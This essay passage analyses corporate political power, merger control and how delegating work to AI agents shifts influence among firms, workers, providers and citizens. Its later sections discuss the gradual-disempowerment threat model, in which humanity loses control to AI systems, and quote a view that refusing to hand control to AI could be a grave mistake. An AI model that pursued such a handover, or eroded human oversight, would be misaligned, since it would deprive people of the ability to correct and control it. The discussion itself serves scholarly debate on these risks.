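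Political harm has no comparable measure. Suppose a merger saves consumers $50 million a year and raises lobbying spending by $140,000 a year, the smaller estimate for an average merger. The merger is good for the public if the lobbying achieves nothing, but bad if it wins a tariff that costs consumers $200 million a year. A judge would have to guess which will happen, years before any legislator proposes a tariff.

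A vague test also makes partisan enforcement easier, and this danger has grown. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*, a Supreme Court decision has left the FTC as beholden to the White House as the Justice Department, the other federal antitrust agency. A president who could block mergers for "political harm" might use that power against the owner of an unfriendly television network. Under a price test, the agency would at least have to show a court some evidence about the market.

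The price test offers little protection against favouritism, however, because an agency can help a friendly company by not suing, and courts rarely review a decision not to act. *Antitrust Paradox* (1979), a review of Bork's book in the Valparaiso University Law Review, also criticised him for leaving his political premises unstated and ignoring ideas of liberty and equality other than his own. Nor does the enforcement record divide neatly by party. Daniel Crane points out in *Antitrust's Unconventional Politics* that leading Democrats attacked thirty years of lax enforcement, although a Democratic president had been in office for more than half of that time.

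The economist Carl Shapiro wants tougher merger enforcement, but he thinks antitrust law is poorly suited to dealing with corporate political power directly and that other laws, such as those on campaign finance and corruption, address it more precisely. His argument is strong where such laws exist and work. But Pitofsky's newspaper bill is stuck in a committee, and legislators are the people a powerful company is best able to influence.

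A competition case brought on ordinary economic grounds can also reduce political power, without anyone having to prove political harm. CFA Institute's *What Can Save Capitalism from a Medici Cycle?* (2018) reports Zingales's view that the government's suit against Microsoft, which began in 1998, stopped the company from monopolising the internet and made room for Google and Facebook. But by 2017 Google was one of Zingales's main examples of corporate influence, so the case may have changed which company was powerful more than it reduced corporate power.

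### Caps on ownership and size

Some rules avoid the measurement problem by setting a numerical limit. In 2004 Congress barred any company from owning stations that reach more than 39 percent of American television households. Officials can apply this rule by counting households, without predicting whether an owner would slant the news.

How regulators count a broadcaster's audience can still become political. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has long counted only half of the households reached by UHF stations, whose signals used to be weaker. A company with only UHF stations could therefore reach 78 percent of households and stay within the 39 percent limit. The FCC abolished this discount in 2016, after digital broadcasting had removed the reason for it, and restored it in 2017 under a new chairman.

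Banks have a similar limit. The 1994 law that relaxed the rules on interstate banking also barred a bank from buying one in another state if together they would hold more than 10 percent of the country's deposits. In 2010 Congress added a limit, based on liabilities, on mergers by large financial companies. Neither limit restricts internal growth, and both exempt purchases of failing banks, so JPMorgan Chase could buy First Republic in 2023 even though it already held more than 10 percent of deposits.

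Congress wrote the bank limits mainly to protect competition and financial stability, so any effect on political influence is a by-product. All such caps are crude. A 39 percent limit stops a harmless broadcaster at 40 percent and permits a fiercely partisan one at 38. But because everyone faces the same limit, it is harder for an official to treat friends and enemies differently.

Media regulators can also measure how much of the public's news comes from outlets under the same control, an approach between a fixed cap and an open political test. The British competition authority did this in 2018 when it reviewed a bid by Fox, Rupert Murdoch's company, for full control of the broadcaster Sky. It concluded that the deal would give the Murdoch family too much influence over public opinion and politics. The government was ready to approve the deal if Fox sold Sky News to Disney, but Comcast outbid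 Fox. This is a rare case in which an authority named political influence as the harm and based a remedy on it. Officials can count a news outlet's audience, but they have no comparable figure for the influence of a cement company or a bank.

### Merger policy in 2026

American agencies still use their 2023 merger guidelines, as Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) shows in its account of a hospital sale. The guidelines cover competition for customers, suppliers and workers, but contain no test for political harm.

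Political concerns can enter merger cases anyway, as they did in the year's largest media deal. According to Skadden's *Quarterly Antitrust Agenda* (2026), the Justice Department declined to challenge Paramount Skydance's $110 billion purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery, which put the news networks CBS and CNN under one owner. Twelve states then sued. The states' claims concerned cinema films and the licensing of cable channels, but the settlement also requires an independent editorial board for CBS and CNN, made up only of journalists. Paramount also gave the British culture secretary binding assurances about the editorial independence of Channel 5 News. The deal closed on 6 October.

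The states therefore obtained a political remedy in a case about economic harm. Unlike a politician's promise, the settlement is a court order, so a court can enforce it. But a judge can check who sits on the board far more easily than whether the owner leaves the newsroom alone. An owner who dislikes the coverage could also cut the newsroom's budget.

The case also suggests that having more than one enforcer helps. Law360's *States Stepping Up Merger Work In First Half Of 2026* (2026) reports that state attorneys general also opposed the broadcaster Nexstar's purchase of its rival Tegna, while federal agencies were settling merger cases. A White House that controls both federal agencies doesn't control the states, though the states have their own politics.

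The European Union has gone further in its stated aims. The European Commission's draft merger guidelines of April 2026, quoted by Vicky Robertson, state that merger control helps maintain "a balance of power that is essential to democratic societies." In *‘Magic Words’ Risk Undermining Significant Progress in Merger Review Guidelines*, the Open Markets Institute welcomes the draft's new policy objectives of media plurality and democratic accountability.

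But the draft contains no separate test for democratic harm. The Commission expects that limiting media concentration will by itself protect diversity, and it leaves full reviews of media plurality to member states. Robertson objects that the most influential digital platforms operate across Europe. In addition, national reviews under the European Media Freedom Act exclude platforms that lack enough editorial control to count as media services, including some important ones.

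The European Commission can consider the variety of news as part of a product's quality. When the French group Vivendi bought the publisher Lagardère in 2023, the Commission examined whether the merged group's publications would become worse or less diverse, and approved the deal on condition that Vivendi sell some businesses. The Commission was assessing harm to readers, but the remedy also reduced one owner's influence over the news.

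Once officials can count effects that nobody has measured, companies will claim unmeasured benefits too. The business group ERT (2026) objected to a passage in the draft that would free the Commission from having to quantify harm to consumers. If the passage stayed, ERT wanted companies to be equally free not to quantify the benefits they claim from a merger. It also asked the Commission to give proper weight to scale, investment and resilience.

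Sofokleousin.gr's *Πράσινο φως σε μεγάλες συγχωνεύσεις στην ΕΕ* (2026), a Greek news report of 4 December, said the EU was about to approve the final merger guidelines, which aim to create European companies strong enough to face American and Chinese rivals. Lawyers quoted there expected officials to have more discretion, with only limited review by the courts. Tommaso Valletti, a co-author of the study on mergers and lobbying and a former chief competition economist at the Commission, said the political climate had changed in favour of such "champions". Teresa Ribera, the commissioner in charge, insists that the purpose is still to prevent "an accumulation of power that can be abused", according to Cleary Gottlieb's *New Draft EC Merger Guidelines*. Although the guidelines mention democracy, they could still lead to larger and more influential companies.

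### What officials have managed to administer

Officials have been able to apply limits on political influence when they had something to count or observe, such as a donation, a layer of ownership or a share of an audience. Outside the media, they have rarely blocked a merger because of its political effects.

Broad "public interest" powers have a worse record. EU countries may interfere with large mergers to protect public security, media plurality and other legitimate interests. The Commission's draft guidelines, which ERT reproduces with its own edits, list five final decisions since 1999 in which the Commission found that a country had broken these rules, and only two in which it approved a measure a country had notified. One of the five concerned Hungary, which had stopped an Austrian insurer from buying a rival's local business. The list overstates how often governments misuse the power,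 because the Commission mostly leaves justified measures alone, but it shows that they do misuse it and that an outside authority can sometimes stop them.

Simple limits also weaken over time. In the earlier tax example, those whose power the tax was meant to limit could use that power to reduce the tax to nothing. Banks campaigned for years to end the ban on combining commercial and investment banking. But that ban lasted 66 years and the Holding Company Act lasted 70, which suggests that limits can take decades to weaken, long enough to do some good.

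Merger control also works only because a merger needs approval at a known moment, when an authority can ask questions and set conditions. A company that becomes powerful by growing, or by changing how it works, usually doesn't need approval.

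## What happens to political power when people and firms delegate to AI

When an insurer replaces 400 of its 600 claims handlers with AI agents, the AI provider gains money and the handlers' union loses leverage. Customers, journalists and courts also lose some of their ability to question decisions about claims, because an AI system is much harder to question than a person.

Researchers have mostly studied these changes one at a time, and have studied some far more than others. Nobody has followed a single decision through all of them, so the links between them are partly inferred.

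### Paying and depending on the provider

Suppose each handler cost $60,000 a year and the agents cost $4 million a year in total. The insurer would save $20 million a year, and the provider's revenue would rise by $4 million. If the provider spent 2 cents of every $100 of revenue on lobbying, as Google did in 2014, its lobbying would rise by $800 a year. If dues were 1 percent of pay, the union would lose $240,000 a year. The union would have spent most of that on bargaining and services for members, but even a twentieth of it, $12,000, is fifteen times the increase in the provider's lobbying.

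AI companies may spend a larger share than Google did, because governments are still deciding how to regulate them. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a network of political funds with more than $100 million to spend on American elections. For comparison, the whole American financial sector donated $260 million in 2006. But the industry doesn't always win. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a provision that would have kept states from regulating AI for years, which several large technology companies had wanted. Judging corporate power by outcomes, as Zingales advises, gives a mixed picture here.

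The preprint *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* links the AI industry's interest in regulatory capture to its concentrated capital and heavy investment in fixed assets, as Zingales's theory would predict. A company can't easily move a data centre, so it has a lot to lose if the rules change after it has built one.

The insurer's dependence on the provider may give the provider more political power than the insurer's payments do. If a regulator found a fault in the agents and wanted to suspend them for a month, the insurer's 200 remaining handlers could settle only about a third of its claims, so it would ask the regulator to wait. If forty insurers used the same provider, all forty would ask, and their customers might join in. The provider would gain these allies without paying for them, much as Uber did when cities tried to ban it. This is an inference, since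 nobody seems to have measured how often customers defend an AI provider.

Acemoglu thinks the people who run AI companies already have too much influence. In a September 2026 article, he writes that their "political influence and wealth have multiplied astronomically". When critics complain that AI systems don't follow human objectives, he asks which humans they mean. Gans (2026) quotes and disputes the article in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*.

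### Workers who are easier to replace

In *Harms of AI* (2021), Acemoglu applies his work with Robinson to automation. He argues that elites accepted democracy partly because they needed workers' cooperation, so automation that makes workers dispensable gives elites less reason to tolerate democracy. He also warns that AI could damage political discourse, which he calls democracy's "most fundamental lifeblood". But he writes that there is not yet conclusive evidence that the harms he describes are imminent or substantial.

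Five years later, the evidence on jobs is still mixed. In an August 2026 interview, *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Acemoglu said there was little sign of wide adoption outside coding, and that employment in customer service had barely changed. Erik Brynjolfsson, who often disagrees with him, tracks young workers with payroll data. The same month, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) put employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI 19 percent below that of their peers, though AI may not explain the whole gap.

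If employers use AI mainly to hire fewer beginners, the political effect could be less visible than in the insurer's case. Suppose instead that the insurer dismisses nobody but doesn't replace the 5 percent of its handlers who leave each year. After ten years, about 360 of the 600 remain. The union has lost two-fifths of its members without a dismissal to strike over, and the young people who would have joined it work elsewhere or have no job.

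Workers can also lose leverage before any of them lose their jobs. An employer that could bring in AI agents during a strike has less to fear from one, even if it never buys the agents. Figures on AI adoption may therefore understate how much leverage workers lose. But the threat works only if the agents can do the job. Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that current systems need "a lot of detailed babysitting", and an insurer whose claims handlers had just gone on strike would have few people left to supervise the agents.

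Acemoglu's forecast suggests that workers won't lose much leverage soon. According to elDiarioAR's *Daron Acemoglu, Nobel de Economía*, he has calculated that AI will raise productivity by only about 0.55 percent over a decade and that firms can profitably automate about 5 percent of today's tasks. He first published estimates of that size in 2024, and AI systems have improved a lot since. Critics think he underestimates AI's benefits. Mint's *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu's views on AI need to be debated* defends him against an article in The Economist that relied partly on unnamed economists to make this criticism. If the critics are right about productivity, his political worry becomes more urgent, because a more capable technology can replace more people. Even 5 percent of tasks could be most of the work in a few occupations, such as claims handling.

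Taxes also encourage automation. Yeni Akit's *Daron Acemoğlu, Nature'a yazdı* reports that Acemoğlu, writing in Nature, argues that governments tax labour and subsidise capital. Where a machine and a worker could do the same job at about the same cost, he says, American taxes give the firm that automates a cost advantage of 20 to 25 percent. Some firms therefore replace workers even though it saves the economy nothing. In the terms of his model with Robinson, ending this bias would have no economic cost today, so an adviser who worries about workers' later power faces no trade-off.

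### Two ways that lost work could weaken democracy

Acemoglu's 2021 essay describes elites who stop needing workers, while his book *What Happened to Liberal Democracy?* (2026) describes workers who stop believing in the system. In *Daron Acemoglu on Why Liberalism Became a Victim of Its Own Success*, an interview with Persuasion, he says that a dictator can survive for a long time without popular support, but that liberal democracy depends on shared prosperity. American middle-class incomes grew by 2.5 percent a year into the 1970s but by only about 0.5 percent in recent decades, according to *Retooling to help democracy revive* (Dizikes, 2026), MIT's account of the book. Acemoglu blames much of this slowdown on computers, which replaced office and factory workers without degrees, while the new jobs went mostly to graduates. Politics then also split by education.

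He fears AI could repeat this on a larger scale. He told Lichtenberg he doesn't think a liberal democracy could survive if 50 to 70 percent of people became jobless and felt dispensable.

The two mechanisms would have different visible effects. If workers mainly lose leverage, the change may be hard to see, because employers and governments just concede less. If workers mainly lose faith, angry voters and new parties should appear, as they did in the places most exposed to robots. Both could happen at once.

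In *AI's Economic Peril*, Bell and Korinek (2023) describe a loop in which AI raises inequality, and inequality weakens democracy by giving the rich more influence and making everyone else more discontented. The weakened democracy then does less to reduce inequality. Their summary, *AI's economic peril to democracy* (2024), warns that a shock such as mass job displacement could speed up the loop, leaving a society with much wider income gaps and a weaker voice for ordinary people.

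Bell and Korinek don't estimate how strong the loop is, but they point out that it can run in the other direction, with stronger democracy reducing inequality. Their proposals include support for unions, taxes that don't favour automation, limits on market concentration and public financing of campaigns. Most of these proposals need the political influence that the loop would take away, which is a good reason to try them early.

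### Decisions that people can't easily question

The insurer's AI agents also make decisions. When a human handler refuses a claim, the customer can ask her why, and a court can make her testify. If she is told to refuse more claims, she can object or tell a journalist. An AI agent will keep a record of its decision, perhaps a better one than she would, but the customer probably can't see the record and may not understand it.

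The best evidence on how people react to delegation to AI comes from a survey experiment about its use in government, *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025). The paper treats AI as a problem of delegation, in which a principal hands a task to an agent it can't fully supervise. An official who delegates to AI may be unable to assess its decisions, may come to depend on it as human expertise disappears, and may leave citizens with no effective way to contest the result.

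Wuttke and colleagues registered their design and hypotheses before collecting data. They recruited 1,201 people in the UK and analysed answers from 1,198. Each person read three short descriptions of government tasks, one each on taxes, welfare benefits and bail. The researchers randomly varied whether a description had humans doing the work, had AI doing it with clear benefits, or added a paragraph about one of the three problems. The table shows how strongly people then agreed that they and the country were losing control over important decisions. The second figure is the first plus the estimated effect.

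| What people read | Felt loss of control (1 to 7) |
| --- | --- |
| Humans do the work | 4.14 |
| AI does it, with benefits | about 4.50 |
| AI, with benefits but hard to assess | 5.43 |
| AI, with benefits but hard to give up | 5.43 |
| AI, with benefits but hard to contest | 5.36 |

Trust in government rose from 3.21 to 3.71 when people read only about the benefits of AI in government, as Wuttke and colleagues had predicted. People also felt less in control, an effect the researchers had not predicted either way. When the description included one of the problems, trust fell below its level for human officials, and between 65.6 and 70.5 percent of people wanted the state to use less AI. Wuttke and colleagues use the term "failure by success" for a process in which early gains lead governments to use AI more widely and the public discovers the problems later.

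The random assignment makes it convincing that the descriptions changed people's feelings, but people's sense of control over their government can differ from their actual control. The experiment also didn't describe human officials at their worst. Bureaucracies can be opaque and hard to challenge too, and a paragraph saying so might have frightened people just as much. The paper gives 45.4 percent both for the share who felt a lack of control under human officials and for the share who then wanted more AI, which may be a coincidence or a misprint.

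Individuals who delegate to AI face a related problem. *Agentic AI* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2026) studies four older tools that act for their users: ad blockers, recommender systems, automated financial advisers and spam filters. Spam filters made each user better off by giving them a much cleaner inbox, but users as a group had less say because organised users lost the ability to challenge how the filters worked.

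Ad blockers show how this can happen. Volunteers kept a public list of what to block, and anyone who disagreed could copy and change it. In 2019 Google announced changes to Chrome extensions that limit how many blocking rules can run at once. Google said the changes improved security and speed. Research gave this some support, finding that about 90 percent of one popular list's rules for blocking resources went unused in typical browsing. But Google also sells more of the ads being blocked than any other company. People who want the older, stronger blockers now have to switch to a browser that still supports them, such as Firefox.

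Gamba and colleagues see a similar pattern emerging with AI agents. In late 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for agents to connect to other software, and the main providers adopted it within a year. An industry foundation now governs it through a board of platform providers, on which users' organisations have no formal seat. Such standards partly determine what an agent can do on a person's behalf, and few voters will ever hear of them, but this one is still new enough to change.

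### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that delegation could end with humanity permanently losing influence over its own societies, even if no AI system ever rebels. In their view, economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well today for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and all three depend on people to do the work, pay taxes, staff the army and pass on ideas. We hardly notice this dependence because we have never seen a society without it.

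American workers receive about 60 percent of national income, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending, so firms make what workers want to buy. If AI does the work, wages shrink and firms cater to whoever has the money. A firm that insists on close human oversight may lose to faster rivals, so few can do so alone. Kulveit and colleagues think people might still be rich in absolute terms, through shares or government payments, but lose their say over what the economy produces. In the worst case, AI operations outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities.

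In one sketch of the transition to full automation, based on work by Korinek and Suh, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. If that is right, workers might be doing unusually well, and so have the least reason to demand protection, just before they lose their leverage.

In culture, an idea that ruined its followers used to die out with them, but that limit weakens if AI systems can produce and spread ideas by themselves. Kulveit and colleagues give a small, mostly harmless example. In 2023 users published their conversations with "Sydney", a moody personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot. The conversations entered the training data of later AI models, some of which adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

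Rulers need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. AI could collect evidence, guard buildings and process cases without them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this future to countries whose governments live on oil revenue and so have less need to listen to their citizens.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the three systems would correct one another, for example by voters taxing AI profits if wages collapsed, because one system's influence on another can do harm as easily as good. Tobacco companies used their money for decades to influence both laws and attitudes to smoking. Some remedies also move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, citizens depend on the state, which no longer depends on their taxes. Bell and Korinek suggest that governments may need new ways to distribute income if jobs disappear. Such payments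 would solve the economic problem but could further reduce citizens' political power.

A simple calculation, which is not in their paper, shows how much people's total loss of influence depends on the strength of the links between the systems. Suppose AI directly removes 10 points out of 100 of people's influence over each system, and each point lost in one system removes another quarter of a point in each of the other two. People then lose 20 points in every system. If the links are 0.4 instead of 0.25, they lose 50, and at 0.5 the losses compound until no influence is left. If the systems instead correct one another, so that each point lost in one restores a quarter of a point in each of the others, people lose only about 7 points. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons why the links could do harm, but nobody knows how strong the links are, or whether on balance they help.

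### Objections to the argument

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that heavy delegation could gradually erode human agency, but point out that delegation alone isn't permanent disempowerment. People may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. An argument for permanent loss has to explain why each of these would fail, whereas Kulveit and colleagues explain only why each would weaken.

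People also may not need to do the work to control the economy. A landlord decides what gets built on his land even if he does none of the building. If people own the AI companies and the systems do what their owners want, production can still serve human wishes. But if few people own shares, the result is rule by a rich minority. That would be bad for everyone else, though humanity as a whole would not have lost control.

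The comparison with oil states is weaker than it looks. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and concluded in 2011 that reliance on oil and minerals did not generally promote dictatorship. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that it did after about 1980, by which time governments had taken over their oil industries and kept more of the profits. If they are right, the effect depends on who collects the revenue. Norway was already a secure democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so a country's institutions at the time probably matter too.

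The claim that competition forces firms to give up oversight assumes that oversight costs them more than it saves. While AI systems make expensive mistakes, a firm that checks their work may beat one that doesn't. This incentive to check weakens as the systems improve, and it never applied to mistakes that harm other people instead of the firm. For example, an insurer loses little by wrongly refusing claims if few customers appeal.

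Acemoglu disagrees about who ends up with the power. At an event in Oxford, he told the Spanish newspaper elDiario.es that the democratic process is losing control to AI, but he attributed this to a handful of companies developing it to automate work and centralise power. He also thinks AI is still far from superhuman. In his account, people lose power to other people, so the older models of politics still apply.

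### Power that no group gains

In Acemoglu and Robinson's models, power moves between groups of people, so if the claims handlers lose some, their employers gain it. Two possibilities don't fit these models.

Power might pass to an AI system that takes no part in politics. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes treating some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, beside people, the state and enterprises, because they already screen job applicants, decide on loans and choose what news people see, with little human involvement. It doesn't claim that these systems are conscious or deserve rights. It traces how economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical power move among the four actors, and calls for checks and balances among them.

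Calling an AI system an actor can take attention away from the company that built it. If the provider can change what the agents do, the provider holds the power, and older models of political power only need to add it to their list of groups. Those models fail if nobody can change the system in practice because the people who understood the work have left and everything else depends on the system. Workers could then strike or riot, but nobody would be able to meet their demands.

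Power might also disappear. Suppose forty insurers adopt agents because their rivals did. Ten years later, their managers approve whatever the agents recommend because nobody on the staff can check it, and the regulator uses a similar system to review the results. The claims handlers have lost their influence over how insurance works, and the managers have lost some of theirs too.

A measure that only compares groups of people would miss a loss of influence by people as a whole. Suppose, using invented figures, that employers once had 60 percent of the influence over an industry's rules and workers had 40 percent. Later, employers have 55 percent, workers have 25 percent, and nobody holds the remaining 20. Employers now have 69 percent of the influence that people still hold, so comparing only the two groups would suggest that employers had gained power. Nobody has shown that an industry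 has reached this point. Kulveit and colleagues suggest watching for it by tracking how many major company decisions AI systems mostly make, and how much money those systems spend without supervision.

### How AI could strengthen citizens

Acemoglu doesn't think any of this is inevitable. He writes in his book that AI "enables multiple feasible paths" (quoted in Hindustan Times' *Liberalism cannot survive without shared prosperity*), and he doesn't trust a handful of technology companies to choose the right one. In testimony to the US Senate, Acemoglu (2023) gave the example of an electrician whose AI tool helps her diagnose rare faults by drawing on similar past cases. She can do harder work, so she is more valuable to her employer. If she is also harder to replace, she keeps the leverage that the claims handlers lost, though this last step is an inference. A tool that lets any beginner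 do her job could have the opposite effect.

Such tools are scarce, according to Yeni Akit's account of his Nature article, because technology companies profit more from automation and because a small, like-minded group in the industry expects machines to surpass and replace people. He wants governments to tax labour and capital income more equally, and to set up independent agencies, modelled on the US National Institutes of Health, that would also fund useful AI projects that companies neglect. Brynjolfsson, who expects much larger productivity gains than Acemoglu does, has also called for AI that complements workers.

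AI can also help people deal with institutions. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses a $900 claim. An appeal with a lawyer costs $500 and succeeds half the time, so it gains the customer $450 on average and isn't worth making. If an AI agent can write an equally good appeal for $20, appealing becomes worthwhile. Once most customers appeal, the insurer has a reason to refuse fewer valid claims. The same tools could explain a long piece of legislation to a voter or help a tenant answer an eviction notice. In Wuttke and colleagues' experiment, people trusted the government more when they read that AI improved its services.

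But these gains go to individuals, and Gamba and colleagues' spam filters show that people can do better individually while losing influence collectively. Each customer might win her appeal while the insurer keeps the rule that led to the refusal. Changing the rule takes an organisation, and AI would have to make organising enormously cheaper to solve the free-riding problem. In the earlier example of landowners and workers, a worker who paid $10 to oppose a law raised her own expected income by about a cent. Influence would have to become more than a thousand times cheaper before she gained more than she paid, and it would also become cheaper for the landowners.

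Gamba and colleagues found that users kept more control where they had formal ways to challenge decisions and could use technology that the dominant company did not own. With financial advisers, users could take part in the US Securities and Exchange Commission's rulemaking. With ad blockers, they could use Firefox. Both options existed before the disputes in which people needed them, and Gamba and colleagues warn that such protections are much harder to rebuild than to defend.

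## Externality theory and political economy compared on AI delegation

An economist advising a government on the insurer's decision about its 400 claims handlers would ask how it affects other people and why the insurer ignores those effects. She would also ask who gains power and how much, what the government should do, and which authority the public could trust to do it. No economist seems to have compared the two theories' answers for AI delegation, so the comparison below is an inference from work on each.

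| Question | Externality theory | Political economy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What is the effect? | A cost to people outside the deal | A change in who can influence the law |
| Why does the insurer ignore it? | It bears a tiny share of the cost | For the same reason, and it may even gain |
| Who gains power? | No answer of its own | Usually groups with money, organisation or control of something others need |
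| How large is the effect? | The harm from one more unit, if someone can measure it | Often a direction, rarely a number |
| What is the remedy? | A tax equal to that harm | Limits on concentration, help for weaker groups, early rules |
| Who can apply it? | A government, which the theory assumes is willing | Authorities that the newly powerful don't control |

### The case for externality theory

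The most developed recent application of externality theory to AI concerns lost customers and does not cover politics. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models an industry whose workers spend part of their pay on its products. A firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps the whole saving, while its rivals bear most of the lost sales.

Suppose 40 firms pay each worker $60,000, and AI can do the same work for $18,000. Displaced workers recover 30 percent of their lost pay elsewhere, and they spend half their income on the industry's products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use these proportions as an illustration. Each replacement saves a firm $42,000 and costs the industry $21,000 in sales, but that firm bears only $525 of the loss. Each further worker is harder to replace, so firms may stop before replacing everyone. But they replace almost twice as many workers as they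 would if they decided together, and both total profits and total wages are lower as a result.

An official could also use the model to set a tax on each replaced worker. The tax equals the part of the loss that falls on rivals, $21,000 × (1 − 1/40), or $20,475. With this tax, each firm replaces as many workers as the 40 firms would have agreed on. A basic income or a tax on profits wouldn't achieve this, because neither changes what a firm gains by replacing one more worker. An agreement among 20 of the 40 firms would make them count half of the loss instead of a fortieth, but any member could do better by breaking it.

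The official doesn't need to get the tax exactly right. A tax set below the true harm leaves part of that harm unpriced (*Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), but in this model a tax at half the right level would still recover about three quarters of the avoidable loss, and any tax below twice the right level is better than none.

The illustration favors the theory because claims handlers don't spend half their pay on insurance. That proportion suits a whole economy better than a single industry. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that a one-industry model understates the problem, since layoffs in one industry reduce spending in all of them. They also say that displacement has not yet happened on the scale their test would need, and that the loss may be too small to detect if workers find new jobs quickly. If those jobs paid more than the old ones, their formula would imply a subsidy.

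An official could add political harm to the same calculation. If she judged that each dismissal cost other people $3,000 by weakening labour law, the tax would rise to $23,475. Acemoglu and Robinson argue for "a different framework, explicitly based in political economy", but their own two-period condition counts the political effect in the same way. A defender of externality theory could fairly say that it needs only one more term.

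### The case for political economy

That official still needs a basis for the $3,000 figure, and externality theory doesn't provide one. Suppose two insurers each dismiss 400 handlers. One runs software that it owns and can repair, and the other rents agents from a provider that also serves 39 of its rivals. Both insurers cause the same lost sales and so owe the same tax, but the second has also added to the provider's influence.

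Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, explains why that matters more for AI than for most products. A few companies could control an input that nearly every other firm needs. They could then cut off a country's access, which would be equivalent to a national strike, or punish a single firm the same way. Carvalho considers this part of a tail risk, an unlikely but catastrophic outcome, that depends on how hard it is for rivals to catch up with the leaders. He regards competition policy as a critical tool. A government that accepted his argument would worry less about how many handlers an insurer dismissed than about whether the insurer could change provider.

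Zingales suggests another way to spot dangerous markets. He compares business to sport, where a large gap between the prizes for first and second place makes doping more tempting. In a winner-take-all market, a small advantage bought from politicians can decide who wins. If AI provision becomes such a market, we should expect the providers to buy political advantages more than the insurers do.

The two theories can recommend opposite policies. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, a monopolist needs no tax because it bears the whole loss of sales, and the problem is worst where many small firms compete. Merging all 40 insurers would therefore solve the problem of lost customers but create the kind of company that Zingales fears. An official would need both theories to weigh these effects against each other, because the first model alone gives no reason to object to the merger.

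Political economy also covers who will set the tax. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas leave political feasibility out of their model and expect that a tax authority could make firms disclose how much they automate. But the employers whose power a tax is meant to limit can use that power to weaken the tax. Jacobs and Zamparelli, in *Towards a Political Economy of Automation*, model the choice of how much to automate as a vote. How much automation a household wants depends on whether it lives mainly on wages or on capital. When wealth is more concentrated than labour, one vote per person leads to less automation than would maximise output, while one vote per dollar may lead to too much. More concentrated wealth moves both outcomes further from the output-maximising level.

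Jacobs and Zamparelli treat the competitive outcome as the one that maximises output, whereas Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that competing firms automate too much. If firms do automate too much, some voter caution that looks excessive is a useful correction.

*Position* (2026) proposes taxing tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process. It draws on Kulveit and colleagues' warning about states that no longer need their citizens' taxes, and argues that governments should pass a token tax before they lose the incentive to do so. But a token tax is itself revenue from AI, so passing one early could bring states closer to not needing their citizens' taxes.

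Delegation can also be hard to undo, and one reason comes from externality theory itself. In *The Reverse Big Push* (2026), all firms may be better off with human teams, yet no firm wants to be the first to rebuild one. Suppose 100 firms have automated. If they all rebuilt their teams, the total gain would be 60. But a team is worth little while other firms have none, so the first rebuilding lowers the total by 0.4, and later ones raise it only after about 20 firms have rebuilt. A Pigouvian tax wouldn't help at the start, when one more automated firm does no harm on balance. The government would need an extra incentive to get firms past the early losses. It would also need to be sure that human teams are better, because otherwise it should leave the firms alone.

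Carvalho adds that people may stop learning skills that AI can supply, leaving fewer skills to rebuild with. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares the resulting dependence to a power grid, which nobody can shut down without enormous damage. Political economy also predicts that the provider and its dependent customers would fight any rule that made insurers employ people again.

### Does the idea cover too much?

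Almost every business decision has some political effect. For example, a supermarket that opens in a small town takes trade from shopkeepers who sit on the council. If shifting political power were enough reason to block a decision, officials could block nearly anything, and Bork's complaint about political goals in competition law would apply to the whole economy.

Honest officials would face the same difficulty. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 large delegation projects do serious political damage. If officials spot 8 of the 10 but also wrongly flag one in ten of the others, they will stop 8 harmful projects and 99 harmless ones.

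Acemoglu and Robinson's rule about groups that are already powerful helps only a little here, because most profitable decisions by large firms favour such groups. Acemoglu and Robinson leave to later research the question of when, if ever, economists "can go on abstracting from politics."

Externality theory had the same problem. Buchanan and Stubblebine partly solved it by distinguishing externalities that merely exist from those worth correcting, where a change could help the people affected without leaving the person responsible worse off. Political economy needs a similar distinction, and Sienicki and Sienicki offer one for the most extreme case by separating delegation from permanent disempowerment. For them, the difference depends on whether people can in practice shape important objectives, challenge decisions and change the arrangements.

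An official could ask smaller versions of these questions about the insurer, such as whether it could go back to human handlers within a year and whether a regulator could suspend the agents without leaving customers unpaid. If both are possible, she could let the decision stand even though it moves some influence toward the employer. Permanent loss is too high a threshold for everyday policy, because even if a union recovers after twenty years without power, its members will have lost a great deal in the meantime.

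Another objection is that a shift in power is a harm only if the new arrangement is worse, and people disagree about that. Supporters of right-to-work laws, for example, think weaker unions are an improvement. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online response to the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that handing decisions to AI could be very good if the AI is aligned, meaning that it does what people want. It describes humans as selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and argues that refusing to hand over control might be a grave mistake.

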